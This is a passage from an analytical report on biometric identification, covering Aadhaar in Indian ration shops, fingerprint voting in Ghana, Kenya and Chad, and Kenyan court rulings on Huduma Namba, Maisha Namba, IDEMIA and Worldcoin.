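| Main fraud before the reform | Officials claimed wages for work nobody had done | Dealers kept real customers' grain |
| People who could not pass the check | Got cash against a paper roster | Needed a code sent to a registered phone |
| Speed | Half of payments after two years | 91% of households reported checks after about six months |
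| Main gain from lower leakage | Went to recipients | Went to the state budget |
| People with a favourable opinion | 93% | 44% |

Because the trials covered two states and two different schemes, nobody can say how much each row of the table contributed to the difference in results. The critics blamed the technology and preferred smartcards, which work without a connection to a central database. Muralidharan and colleagues doubted that the technology was to blame, because shops that checked fingerprints online did no worse than those that worked offline. They thought the governments had different aims, with Andhra Pradesh setting out to improve payments for recipients and Jharkhand to save money.

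The best clue about the fallback is a study of Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, where ration shops also used Aadhaar. The study found few reports of people going without rations because of the check, and attributed this to the several ways shops could override a failed scan. Krishna used the same technology as Jharkhand for the same benefit, although better administration could also explain some of the difference.

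### A bad transition or a bad ranking

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how Jharkhand managed the change. The state moved too fast, offered no manual override and held dealers responsible for old stock. These faults were all fixable. By May 2018 more than 99% of ration cards had a linked Aadhaar number, partly because the state had deleted many of the cards without one.

The other reading is that these management decisions put preventing fraud ahead of preventing hunger. They pass the earlier test for an encoded value, because Andhra Pradesh had shown that a paper roster was possible, and Jharkhand's choice shifted the burden of failed checks onto the poorest cardholders, who had no say in it. Strict refusal wasn't necessary to reduce fraud, since leakage in Andhra Pradesh's work scheme fell by 41% while half the payments were made without a card. Jharkhand's mistakes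 also all went against cardholders, whereas a government that was only in a hurry might have been expected to make a few in their favour.

The two readings mostly agree about the facts, but the second explains more of them. Haste can explain why some households had no linked number, which the state could fix with time, but not why there was no override, which people with worn fingers will need for as long as the readers are in use. Jharkhand's officials set the ranking, following a central government directive, and it was not built into the Aadhaar database. Another country could buy the same readers and write a kinder rule, but it would have to write that rule itself because the system Jharkhand switched on refused people by default.

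### Face scans and new fallbacks in 2026

Aadhaar is now part of most Indian welfare. In their review, Muralidharan and colleagues counted 183 central government schemes that used it and 301 state uses. They also cited a 2019 survey estimate that about 330 million people regularly used it to get rations.

Officials have been adding other ways to pass the check. In June 2026, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that one district had introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration depots to help old people and labourers whose fingerprints fail. But anyone who has had lenses put in their eyes since enrolling must first update their Aadhaar record. If this includes cataract surgery, the rule will apply to many of the old people the scanners were meant to help.

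On 1 October 2026, Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए* (2026) reported that UIDAI had since launched face authentication for ration distribution to prevent irregularities. A face scan could help a bricklayer with worn fingers if it is an extra option, but as another compulsory step it would add a check that he could fail. Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* reported that cardholders in Jammu and Kashmir feared that face scans had become compulsory, until the region's top food official said that they could collect their rations without one.

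Deadlines like those that preceded Jharkhand's cancellations have continued elsewhere. Karnataka told every ration cardholder to complete an Aadhaar check by 30 September 2026, and Hruthin (2026) warned in *ಸೆಪ್ಟೆಂಬರ್ 30ರೊಳಗೆ Ration Card e-KYC ಕಡ್ಡಾಯ* that those who missed the deadline would lose their free rice. Ten days before the deadline, people were queuing from seven in the morning at an Aadhaar centre in Mysuru (Star of Mysore, *Ration card e-KYC*, 2026). Crowds and server failures at the ration shops led the state to plan an app that would let people do the check at home with a face scan (Hruthin, *Ration Card e-KYC ಮಾಡಿಸಲು ಮುಗಿಬಿದ್ದ ಜನ*, 2026).

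From 1 October 2026, the central government required an Aadhaar biometric check for subsidised cooking-gas refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, saw this as ending any real choice about having an Aadhaar number. Fake accounts used to be the main fraud in cooking gas, so an identity check makes more sense there than it did in Jharkhand's ration shops. But Muralidharan and colleagues point out that where fake accounts are the problem, it may be enough to link an account to Aadhaar once or check it every few years.

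Two weeks later, the social justice ministry issued a notification that people can receive its benefits without Aadhaar, and that officials should accept other documents if a biometric check fails, as Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reported. This resembles the paper roster in Andhra Pradesh, and the Supreme Court had already told governments in 2018 to provide such alternatives. But the ministry doesn't run the ration shops, and Jharkhand's rules also provided a fallback. Finding out whether the new one works in practice would take another survey like Jharkhand's, which asked people what they had actually received.

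## Election studies: biometric voter registration in Africa

Fingerprint readers can fail at polling stations in the same ways as in ration shops, but a voter who goes home without voting cannot come back next month. Election commissions adopted biometrics for registration well before polling-day checks, which need a working reader at every station. In 2021, all but 15 African countries used biometrics to register voters, but only Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria used them to check voters at the polls (Debos, *Biometrics and the disciplining of democracy*, 2021). Polling-day checks have since become common. *Smart Tech, Old Tricks* (German Institute for Global and Area Studies, 2025) examined 120 presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan countries between 2006 and 2025 and found that only a few still used no digital tools.

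### What fingerprints can catch

Deduplication can find people who have registered twice, but it only helps if officials act on the matches. Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis write in *Digital Dilemmas* that an audit before the 2011 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo found 700,000 duplicates, and officials ruled that it was too late to remove them. At the polling station, a fingerprint check can stop someone from voting twice or under another person's name. These checks also produce a count of verified voters, so extra ballots in the box suggest ballot stuffing.

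Biometric registration cannot prevent many other kinds of fraud. In *Biometric Elections in Poor Countries*, Gelb and Diofasi (2016) mention intimidation, vote buying, altered tallies and rules that keep some groups off the roll, and warn that politicians may switch to these. Registration can also be a means of fraud. Cheeseman and colleagues describe how Mozambique's government held down registration in opposition areas in 2014 by sending poor equipment and badly trained teams there.

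Fingerprints also cannot show whether someone is old enough to vote. When Ghana's Electoral Commission re-registered the whole electorate in 2012, it found thousands of double registrations. It also found children on the new roll but had no legal power to remove them, so it could only ask them not to vote and ask their parents and teachers to discourage them. For *Biometric technology for voter identification*, Effah and Debrah (2018) interviewed 51 Ghanaian officials, party representatives and voters about that election. They also found that foreigners could register with a health insurance card, which the Supreme Court did not rule out as proof of citizenship until 2016.

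### Ghana's broken machines

For the December 2012 election, Ghana's electoral commission sent a fingerprint reader to each of about 26,000 polling stations, along with 7,500 spares. Only people whose hands were too badly damaged to give prints could vote without the fingerprint check.

Many of the machines broke down. *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud* (Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet, 2021) draws on an experiment that could show where. The researchers were studying fraud with Ghana's main coalition of election observers. They took 60 constituencies in four of the country's ten regions, sampled 30% of the polling stations in each, and randomly chose which would have an observer all day. Observers went to 1,292 stations, and about 1,000 others served as the comparison.

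| Share of polling stations where | Observer present | No observer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine broke down | 17% | 35% |
| The paper roll did not match the official number of voters | 13% | 26% |
| The box held more ballots than people who had voted | 3% | 6% |

The difference in ballot boxes could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The gap in breakdowns is probably smaller than it looks, because observers may have shifted some breakdowns to unwatched stations nearby. Golden and colleagues could allow for this because they had sent observers to 30% of the sampled stations in some constituencies and to 50% or 80% in others. In the 30% constituencies, 28.5% of the unwatched stations had a breakdown. Compared with those stations, observers reduced breakdowns by 11 percentage points, or about 40%, rather than by half.

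The observers were told not to touch the equipment and were not trained to repair it, so they must have changed how other people behaved. Golden and colleagues suspect that some of the breakdowns were sabotage. Each station had agents from the main parties, who could have stolen the spare batteries or left the reader in the sun to overheat. If officials go back to the paper roll when a reader breaks, it is easier to vote twice. Where the machines worked, about 3% of stations had too many ballots in the box, with or without an observer. Where they broke down, the figure was 5% with an observer and 12% without.

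Neglect could also explain most of this. Temporary staff were supposed to change the batteries every five hours, and when they were late the machines could freeze for two hours or more. People tend to do a dull job more carefully when someone is watching. Effah and Debrah attribute the breakdowns to harsh weather, batteries and poor training, and do not mention a plot.

Two patterns are weak evidence of sabotage. Breakdowns were more common in constituencies where the previous presidential vote had been close (28%) than in party strongholds (20%), and officials have no obvious reason to be more careless in a close race. Among stations without observers, the breakdown rate was also about 10 percentage points higher in constituencies with many observers than in those with few, which could mean that saboteurs moved to unobserved stations. The first difference is only just statistically significant,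 and the second is not significant.

The measurement is also a problem, because observers recorded breakdowns as they happened, while at unwatched stations researchers asked party agents after the polls closed. An agent who expected to lose had a reason to exaggerate. When Golden and colleagues kept only the unwatched stations where two people, usually agents of rival parties, gave the same answer, the gap was still 16 points. The experiment is good evidence that machines ran better when a neutral person was in the room, but much weaker evidence about why.

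When the fingerprint readers failed, President John Mahama asked the commission to accept valid voter cards. It refused and extended voting to a second day, although some local officials let people vote without the fingerprint check. The extra day gave people another chance to vote if their station's reader had broken, but it didn't help a labourer whose ten fingers the reader had rejected. Ghanaian regulators, not a foreign vendor, wrote the rule requiring the check.

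The losing party asked the Supreme Court to throw out votes cast without the check, and lost five to four. The commission then had the machines reprogrammed to warn of low batteries, trained its staff better and gave voters the machines didn't recognise other ways to vote. Cheeseman and colleagues report far fewer problems in 2016, as we would expect if poor fit had caused much of the trouble.

### Faith in machines

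Cheeseman and colleagues asked why governments kept buying election technology despite growing evidence of its limits. They drew on observers' reports, opinion surveys, interviews and their own observation of elections in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. One of their answers is that large contracts attract people who want a share of the money. The other is that faith in technology persists even after it fails. In October 2017, a month after Kenya's Supreme Court had annulled a highly digital election, 58% of Kenyans still agreed that elections using digital technology are "always more free and fair".

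Faith in election technology can weaken older safeguards. Kenya had about 17,000 domestic observers in 2007 but just over 7,000 in 2013, when donors were spending heavily on equipment. Cheeseman and colleagues link the two, and aid officials told them that buying equipment usually left less money for observers, though how much of the fall this caused is unknown. More than 10% of Kenyan polling stations also had no opposition agent in 2013, so the opposition struggled to prove its claims of fraud. Ghana's opposition, by contrast, distrusted the electoral commission in 2016, trained its own agents and collected photographs of the result sheets, a check that would have worked even if the machines had failed.

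Debos did fieldwork in Chad, where Idriss Déby had ruled since seizing power by force. The government and the main opposition parties discussed biometric registration in 2007, in talks that the European Union encouraged. The opposition agreed to stop boycotting elections in exchange for biometrics and other guarantees. The agreement also provided for taking politics and soldiers out of public administration, which never happened. Registration began in 2015 and cost about €24.5 million for 6.3 million voters, or nearly €4 each.

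The new roll had fewer duplicates, and the share of women on it rose from 43% in 2011 to 52%. Registration also gave people a free card that the police accepted as identification, when fewer than 30% of adults had a national identity card. But official turnout in Déby's home department was 106.71% in the 2016 election, which he won in the first round. Soldiers voted a day early under the eyes of their officers, and some who did not vote for Déby were arrested and allegedly tortured. Biometric registration could not have prevented this intimidation. Debos argues that the system was politically useful to Déby because it made the election look modern without threatening him.

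### Kenya, 2007 to 2017

Kenya's system grew out of the disputed count of December 2007, when the electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner over Raila Odinga. In the violence that followed, more than 1,100 people died and about 500,000 fled their homes. An official review criticised the lack of transparency in how results were tallied. It recommended that constituencies tally votes by computer and send the results, including the figures for each polling station, electronically to the national centre. Parliament then let a new commission use whatever technology it considered appropriate, without setting detailed rules.

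The commission invited bids for biometric registration kits in March 2012. Gelb and Diofasi report that 29 companies replied, four committees reached three conclusions about who should win, and the commission's chief executive cancelled the tender in July. The Canadian government then offered to help finance the kits, but only if Kenya bought them from a company Canada approved. Without competitive bidding, Canada chose Safran Morpho, a French company that had taken part in the cancelled tender. (Safran Morpho is now IDEMIA, which campaigners later sued in France.) The contract was worth $75 million and covered 15,000 kits, which was 5,250 more kits than planned because the delays had left less time for registration. Interest and insurance on the loan raised the bill to $106 million.

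Registration went fairly well, but the technology had serious problems on election day in March 2013. The polling-day readers, which came from a different supplier, failed at some point in more than half of the polling stations. The electronic results system multiplied the number of rejected ballots by eight and then largely stopped working. Officials went back to paper, and the Supreme Court upheld Uhuru Kenyatta's victory over Odinga.

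Many people involved blamed the number of suppliers, so for 2017 the commission bought one type of tablet from Safran Morpho that could both identify voters and send results. The opposition wanted no paper fallback because it thought officials would use one to cheat. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the main coalitions failed to agree on the question in December 2016, and the governing side eventually forced through a manual fallback without opposition support.

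For *The (un)making of electoral transparency through technology*, Passanti and Pommerolle (2022) followed the preparations in Nairobi for Kenya's 2017 election. They found that the supplier understood the system much better than the electoral commission did, and that nobody had arranged for it to pass on this knowledge. About a week before the vote, police found the body of Chris Msando, the commission's head of information technology, who had been murdered. At a public rehearsal two days later, a member of the advisory committee told the researchers that the commission's technicians could not run the system without him.

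On 8 August the tablets reached 97% of polling stations and worked in 92% of those. The head of each station typed in the totals and attached a photograph of the signed paper form. The typed totals appeared on a giant screen in Nairobi almost at once, but about a quarter of the forms were still missing when the commission declared Kenyatta the winner with 54%. Odinga said that someone had hacked the servers, and at a press conference his coalition handed out what it said were server logs. None of the journalists, analysts or observers there could tell whether the logs were genuine.

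The Supreme Court ordered the commission to give Odinga's side access to its servers and logs. The commission refused full access, citing security, while the supplier's staff told Passanti and Pommerolle that the court's experts lacked the time and skill. On 1 September a majority of the judges annulled the election. They held that the signed forms, not the typed totals, were the legal record, and that the commission had declared a result without all of them. Because the commission had also "contumaciously disobeyed" the order on the servers, the judges accepted that either someone had interfered with the data or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify it. They did not decide who had won.

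Odinga boycotted the new election in October, and Kenyatta won 98% of the vote on a turnout of 38%, down from nearly 80%. The supplier received a second contract, worth €20 million, to run the system again. It accepted audits and issued press releases, but this time it did not stream the typed totals.

Domestic politics, rather than the fingerprint checks, was a large part of why the Supreme Court annulled Kenya's August 2017 election. A commissioner and later the chairman of the electoral commission said that the government was interfering in its work. The closed, supplier-run system made things worse, because an honest commission with full control of its own servers could have answered Odinga's challenge in days.

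### Whose distrust?

Critics often say that biometric voting builds in outsiders' distrust of local officials. A fingerprint reader replaces the clerk's judgment about whether a voter is the person on the paper roll. Foreign companies, aid agencies and experts have done much to promote and pay for the technology. Debos writes that biometrics is popular because people see it as a way to remove human agency, and the corruption that goes with it, from elections. She also connects biometrics to a kind of Western support for democracy that focuses on procedures and does not challenge the regime.

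In Chad, opposition parties wanted stricter checks than international advisers did, which suggests that outsiders were not the source of the distrust. The parties demanded "comprehensive biometrics", with fingerprint checks at the polling station as well as at registration. The government said this would cost too much, and the advisers thought it unnecessary and likely to delay the vote. In Ghana, opposition parties and civic groups also pressed for fingerprint checks on polling day. In Kenya, the opposition wanted machines with no paper fallback, and the election commission had considered an electronic results system as early as 2002, well before the violence that donors and officials usually cite as the reason for it.

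Outsiders had some influence on local demand. A Chadian politician told Debos that biometrics was the opposition's own decision, but that people from the EU had inspired it. One vendor sponsored a council of retired election officials to promote digital voting. A former Ghanaian MP who hoped for electronic voting told Cheeseman and colleagues that British voters put a card into a machine with no party agents present, although Britain votes on paper.

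Distrust of these systems seems to come mainly from African opposition parties' distrust of their own governments, for which they had good reason. They stop wanting a machine when they think the government will control it. In 2018, for example, Congolese opposition parties rejected touchscreen voting machines because they feared the machines would make fraud easier.

The systems do meet the earlier test for an encoded value. Other safeguards were available, such as ink on voters' fingers and more party agents, and strict fingerprint checks shift the burden of preventing fraud onto people with worn hands, who did not choose them. But local politicians and regulators made most of the choices. The foreign contribution is easier to see in the terms of supply, such as a loan tied to one company or servers that the buyer could not run. Under those terms, Kenyans who distrusted their officials now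 had to trust a French company as well.

### When the cost is justified

Gelb and Diofasi compared the cost of biometrics with the damage from a violent dispute. The technology pays for itself if

reduction in the probability of violence × cost of the violence > cost of the technology

Kenya spent about $106 million on biometric equipment in 2013, or about $7.40 per voter. In the other countries with data, the cost per voter ranged from $1.80 in the Democratic Republic of Congo to $46 in Côte d'Ivoire. If post-election violence would cost Kenya 5% of a year's GDP, or about $2.7 billion, the equipment had to reduce the chance of violence by just under 4 percentage points to cover its cost. If violence would cost only 1% of GDP, the equipment had to reduce the chance by 19 points.

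The calculation behind the 4-point figure shows only how much the technology would have to reduce violence, not that it does so. Gelb and Diofasi say that cheaper methods might do as well, and they recommend biometrics only under certain conditions. Politicians must value winning an election that others accept as fair, which rules out governments that would never accept defeat. Democracy must be fragile enough for a dispute to turn violent, or there is little to prevent. People must broadly agree on who is a citizen, and the opposition must be able to campaign and use the media. Donors should insist on open procurement and enough time for testing, and should ask whether the opposition thinks the technology would fix the worst problems if it worked.

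Kenya met some of the political conditions in 2013 but failed badly on procurement and testing. Chad did not meet the political conditions in 2016, so better equipment would have made little difference. Cheeseman and colleagues similarly find that technology helps most where the election commission is already independent.

Gelb and Diofasi also want countries to stop registering everyone from scratch for each election. Tanzania registered 23.2 million voters in four months before its 2015 election, while its national identity programme had enrolled 2.4 million people in four years. They recommend feeding the voter data into the permanent registers, as Tanzania planned to do. This would save money, but it would put fingerprints that people gave to vote into a database with many other uses. Debos found that Chad had collected its voters' biometrics in a legal void, with no public discussion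 of privacy.

GIGA reported in 2025 that court cases followed 82 of the 120 presidential elections it studied, or 68%. Of 80 petitions it examined, 59 centred on disputes about digital tools. The share of Africans who do not trust their election commission at all has more than doubled over the past two decades. Contracts have also caused repeated scandals. For example, the Congolese commission bought its 2018 voting machines for about $160 million without the tender that the law normally required.

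GIGA's conclusion that technology is fuelling the doubts it was supposed to remove goes further than the figures allow. Almost every recent election in the study used digital tools, so there are few paper elections to compare them with. Petitioners will cite machines more often as machines become more common, as they once cited ballot boxes. GIGA counts the court ruling that annulled Malawi's 2019 presidential election among its landmark technology cases, but the most notorious evidence was correction fluid on paper tally sheets. A losing candidate who takes server logs to court is also doing something much less dangerous than calling supporters into the streets, which Gelb and Diofasi hoped the technology would help prevent.

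## Court records: Huduma Namba and the law

In September 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election, partly because election officials would not give access to their servers. Seventeen months later campaigners asked the High Court to stop the government's next large database, Huduma Namba. The government had published very little about the system, so much of what outsiders know comes from affidavits and cross-examination.

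### The petitions of 2019

Three organisations sued: the Nubian Rights Forum; the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a campaign group; and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body. Parliament had created the system in late 2018 through a few clauses in an act that amended many unrelated laws. The petitioners said that this obscured a major change and that the Senate should have voted on it. They objected to the clauses on DNA and GPS coordinates, and to the collection of fingerprints before Kenya had a data protection law. They also feared that people without a number would lose access to healthcare, fertiliser subsidies and schools. Many Nubians lacked the papers to get a number.

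On 1 April 2019 the judges let registration go ahead on condition that nobody had to take part. They also barred officials from analysing or using the data before the judgment. The government removed a line calling registration mandatory from its form. The order protected people at the time, but it later weakened the petitioners' case. When the judges considered consent, they noted that nobody had testified to being forced and found that the government had collected the data with consent.

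### A policeman without papers

Kenya's Nubians mostly descend from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought to East Africa more than a century ago, and many live in Kibera, a crowded part of Nairobi. Fatuma Abdulrahman, an official of the Nubian Rights Forum, testified that Nubians got papers like other Kenyans until the 1990s. Then their claim to land in Kibera became contentious, and people began to call young Nubians foreigners. After the bombing of the American embassy in 1998, officials also treated them as a security risk. In 2014, Parliament wrote the vetting of applicants into law.

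The vetting committee in Kibera sits only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Shafi Ali Hussein, the Forum's chairman, listed its members as two registrars, a district administrator, an intelligence officer, two police officers and one Nubian elder. An applicant must first get an affidavit from community elders. Two African Union bodies had already ruled against Kenya over its treatment of Nubians, in 2011 and 2015, and Abdulrahman said the government had not carried out their recommendations.

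Hussein also told the court about the *kipande*, a pass with fingerprints that the colonial government made African men carry. He called it a "diabolical system". He said that during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, the authorities began taking full sets of fingerprints from the Kikuyu and related peoples. Kenya's older identity system was also an import, and it was harsher than Aadhaar as the petitioners described it.

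The Forum's main example of an excluded person was Ahmed Khalil Kafe, born in 1946, who had served in the police from 1965 to 1972 and guarded the president. He lost his papers in a theft around the time he left the force. When he applied for a new identity card, officials could not find his fingerprints in their records. Without the card he could not register a phone number or open an M-Pesa account. When he tried to enrol for a Huduma Namba at a mosque in Kibera in April 2019, staff sent him away.

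The High Court of Kenya rejected the discrimination claim in January 2020 because the 2018 act applied to everyone in the same way and the evidence was weak. The vetting rule came from the 2014 law, which the petitioners had not challenged. The judges called Kafe's testimony inconsistent and "not quite reliable", since he had spoken of trying for four years but had applied only in November 2018, 46 years after losing his papers. They also cited Hussein's letter thanking the registration bureau for a local campaign as a sign that Nubians were content. Hussein had explained that he wrote it out of goodwill towards officials he had to work with.

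The first reason is legally defensible, but it let the judges consider the enrolment rule only apart from the vetting that made it harmful. People who cannot get past the vetting committee cannot enrol. By the test used earlier, requiring existing papers encodes a value, because Aadhaar's introducers were a known alternative and the people without papers had no say. Kenyan politicians had written both rules, so little of the harm to Nubians came from any foreign design.

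The second reason shows a general limit of court evidence. Cross-examination tests people's claims well. Under questioning, the government's own witness, Jerome Ochieng, conceded that there were no rules for the system apart from an executive order. But a court hears only from the witnesses the lawyers bring, and here the judges had one man's muddled story. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen Nubians would have shown how many people the enrolment staff had turned away. The ruling therefore establishes that the Forum did not prove discrimination, but it is poor evidence on whether any occurred.

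### What the judges allowed

The petitioners won on DNA and GPS coordinates. The judges found that officials could not use DNA to identify people on the spot, because comparing samples takes time and expertise. They also found that the state had admitted it could not process samples for the whole population. DNA also reveals information about a person's relatives. On GPS, the judges relied on an American case in which police had attached a tracker to a suspect's car. The comparison is loose, because the coordinates of a house do not track the person who lives there, as Ochieng had tried to explain. The judges still had a sound reason to object, since the state had not shown that it needed the coordinates to identify anyone.

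Even this victory was conditional, because the judges declared the collection of DNA and GPS data unconstitutional only to the extent that no specific law authorised it with safeguards. Parliament could therefore try to authorise the collection through a more careful law.

The judges allowed the collection of the rest of the data. They held that fingerprints and photographs were necessary for identification, and that ministries could reasonably save money by adding questions on subjects such as farming. On fingerprints they adopted a passage from the Indian Supreme Court, which had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a fingerprint or an iris scan because people use them "solely for authentication". That passage is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Kenyan judgment, where the judges call biometric data sensitive and intrusive and list surveillance, profiling and identity theft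 among the dangers of storing it centrally.

The judges also declined to rule on several questions relevant to who designed the system. They could not assess the purchase of the registration kits because nobody had produced evidence of the tender. They would not choose between a central and a dispersed database, which they considered beyond their jurisdiction and abilities. They rejected the complaint about secrecy because the petitioners had never formally requested the information.

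The judges also did not treat the system as foreign to Kenyan values. The petitioners had warned that it resembled Aadhaar, but the judges would not say whether the design was archaic or modern. They had found that a national identity system served the public interest, so they had little reason to ask where the idea came from.

The judges accepted that some people risked exclusion because they had no documents or because their fingerprints were poor. They didn't consider this enough to strike the system down, but they wanted rules on how such people would enrol. This requirement became part of the most important order in the judgment, which allowed the government to continue only after it had enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". As an example of such rules, the judges named four sets of Indian regulations on Aadhaar, which the petitioners had cited as a warning.

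### The cart before the horse

Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act in November 2019, after the hearings ended. The judges noted that the Act still lacked detailed regulations and a commissioner to enforce it, and that it did not define a child, although the identity system would cover children. The government then issued rules for civil registration and appointed Immaculate Kasait as the first Data Commissioner. She took office on 16 November 2020. Two days later the government announced that it was rolling out the Huduma Card.

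The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for the enforcement of Kenya's constitution, went back to court with the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai. They relied on section 31 of the new act, which requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned, and explain how the organisation will address those risks.

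Kasait opposed the case, arguing that the government had collected the data in early 2019, before the act existed, and that courts presume a new duty does not apply retroactively. She also said the applicants should have complained to her office first. Justice Jairus Ngaah pointed out that she could not rely on the act to block the lawsuit while denying that it covered the data.

In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Ngaah ruled that section 31 did apply. He reasoned that the duty to protect privacy was not new, because the constitution had imposed it since 2010 and the act only gave it effect. The state, he said, had put "the cart before the horse" by collecting data first and legislating afterwards, and had to accept the consequences. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered an impact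 assessment before the government processed any more data.

Afronomicslaw's *Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Human Rights Duty of State?* singles out the finding that the act applied retrospectively to a system the government had planned before it. Ngaah probably didn't need to apply the act retrospectively, because printing millions of cards in November 2020 was itself a use of personal data, and by then the act had been in force for a year. A ruling on that ground would have been harder to attack, but the broader one gave campaigners more because it treated the assessment as a way of honouring a constitutional right that already existed.

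The ruling also, oddly, made it easier for an organisation to sue than for a person whose data was in the system. Ngaah dismissed Ghai's claim because Ghai, whose own data was in the system, should have complained to the commissioner first. The Katiba Institute, an organisation with no biometric data of its own, could not complain to her and was therefore free to go to court. This distinction helped campaigners in later cases.

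By the time of the judgment, the government had already spent 10 billion shillings (about $90 million) and officials claimed to have issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. An impact assessment is most useful when designers can still choose what data to collect and where to store it. One written after a national registration drive could describe the risks, but most ways of reducing them would by then be expensive.

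The courts also disagreed about whether the 2018 act needed a Senate vote. The 2020 bench had held that it did not. Ngaah noted that another three-judge bench had since struck down the act, along with others, because the National Assembly had passed them without the Senate. The government had appealed, and he decided the case without waiting for the outcome.

### Maisha Namba

William Ruto won the presidency in 2022, and his government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, or "life number". It combines a unique personal number with a chip card, a digital identity and a national population register. The dispute over it was similar to the one over Huduma Namba.

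In December 2023 the Katiba Institute persuaded Justice John Chigiti to suspend Maisha Namba, again over the missing impact assessment. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Rollout of New Digital IDs* quotes his order, in which he found only "an arguable case" that deserved a hearing. He halted the cards without deciding whether they were lawful. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* nonetheless presented the suspension as a repeat of the 2021 ruling.

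Kenya's High Court lifted its suspension of Maisha Namba issuance in February 2024, when 600,000 people were waiting for new or replacement identity cards, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. The case moved to the court's constitutional division, according to Eastleigh Voice's *High Court lifts order, State free to implement Maisha Namba*.

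The second halt came on 25 July 2024, after the rights group Haki na Sheria told the court that the government was planning a mass biometric enrolment. Justice Lawrence Mugambi reasoned that the damage would be hard to undo if judges later found the system unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID*. On 12 August he reversed himself, saying that a long halt was against the public interest. Government lawyers had told him that about 1.2 million applicants could not get their cards, and a senior official warned that some would lose jobs, Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* reported.

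The July order cannot explain most of that backlog. Ibrahim (2026), in *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*, reported that the state produced over 1.5 million identity cards between January and May 2026, a period officials described as accelerated. Even at that pace, about 300,000 cards a month, eighteen days of lost printing would account for roughly 180,000 cards, so about a million of the people waiting in August 2024 must have been waiting for other reasons.

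The government's argument still had force because the Maisha card had become the ordinary national identity card. When a judge stopped the new system, people could not go back to the old one, and the order hurt teenagers who needed a first card to get a job or a phone line. In 2019, a judge could freeze Huduma Namba and Kenyans would keep using the cards they had. The more of the old system the state retires, the harder it is for courts to halt the replacement, whatever they think of it.

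The August 2024 ruling settled only whether the state could issue cards while the constitutional challenge continued. *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) reported that the rollout was still continuing in July 2026 despite data protection objections. Ibrahim also reported that officials had digitised more than 42 million vital records in the 2025/26 financial year to improve civil registration. Critics of biometric databases have long said that governments should repair the registers of births and deaths first, but Kenya is repairing them while it issues the cards.

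### Aadhaar before India's Supreme Court

Indian campaigners had taken a similar dispute to the Supreme Court, which ruled on Aadhaar in September 2018. Four of the five judges upheld the core of the scheme, including the rule that people must use Aadhaar to receive subsidies. They stopped private companies from demanding it under the Aadhaar Act, and told the authority running the scheme to keep authentication records for six months instead of five years. Children could leave the scheme when they turned 18.

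The majority dealt with exclusion much as the Kenyan judges later did. The government put the rate of failed checks at 0.232%, and the majority thought it wrong to scrap a system that worked for almost everyone because of a problem officials could fix. But that figure is an average and has the same weakness as the 2% in the ration shop example. At a billion checks a month, it would mean about 2.3 million failures a month.

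Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. He thought that constitutional rights should not depend on whether a machine worked, however rarely it failed. He also called the government's use of a money bill to pass the act a fraud on the constitution, because much of the act had nothing to do with public money. The lower house can pass a money bill without the upper house's consent. The majority accepted that it was a money bill. Kenya's National Assembly likewise created Huduma Namba without the Senate, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence, since governments in a hurry tend to avoid the second chamber.

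Later evidence supports Chandrachud's view on exclusion. Both courts assumed that good rules would protect people who failed the check. Jharkhand's rules provided a fallback, a code sent to a phone, but the families who most needed it could not use it. Muralidharan and colleagues published those results in 2020, after the hearings in both cases. If the Kenyan judges had seen them, they might still have allowed the system, but they would have had reason to ask for proof that a fallback worked before the cards were issued.

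### Suing the suppliers

None of these rulings applied to IDEMIA, the company that made the kits. In July 2022 the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and the European group Data Rights sued it in Paris under a 2017 French law that requires the largest French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious human rights abuses linked to their business. The groups said IDEMIA's plan did not deal properly with the risks of supplying biometric equipment for a system like Huduma Namba.

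The parties settled in 2023 after mediation, and IDEMIA agreed to strengthen its plan. This was a gain for the campaigners because the change applied to the company's sales in other countries as well as in Kenya. Because the case settled, the French judges never decided how far a firm that sells scanners is responsible for a government that turns away people without papers. On the evidence from Nairobi, IDEMIA had a weak link to that harm, since Kenyan officials chose the enrolment rules. Its role in security and in what happened to the fingerprints would have been a better question for a trial.

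Kenyan judges did exercise authority directly over foreign companies in the Worldcoin case. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb, so that each person could sign up only once, and paid participants in tokens. The foreign companies were registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and a Kenyan firm helped run the scanning.

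In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had broken the Data Protection Act. They had started without registering, and had carried on after the Data Commissioner told them in June 2022 to restrict their work. They said they had submitted an impact assessment, but the judge found they had not carried out the one section 31 requires. She also held that people had not given free and informed consent, because the companies offered tokens and gave vague explanations, and because operators sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms for them. She ordered the biometric data destroyed.

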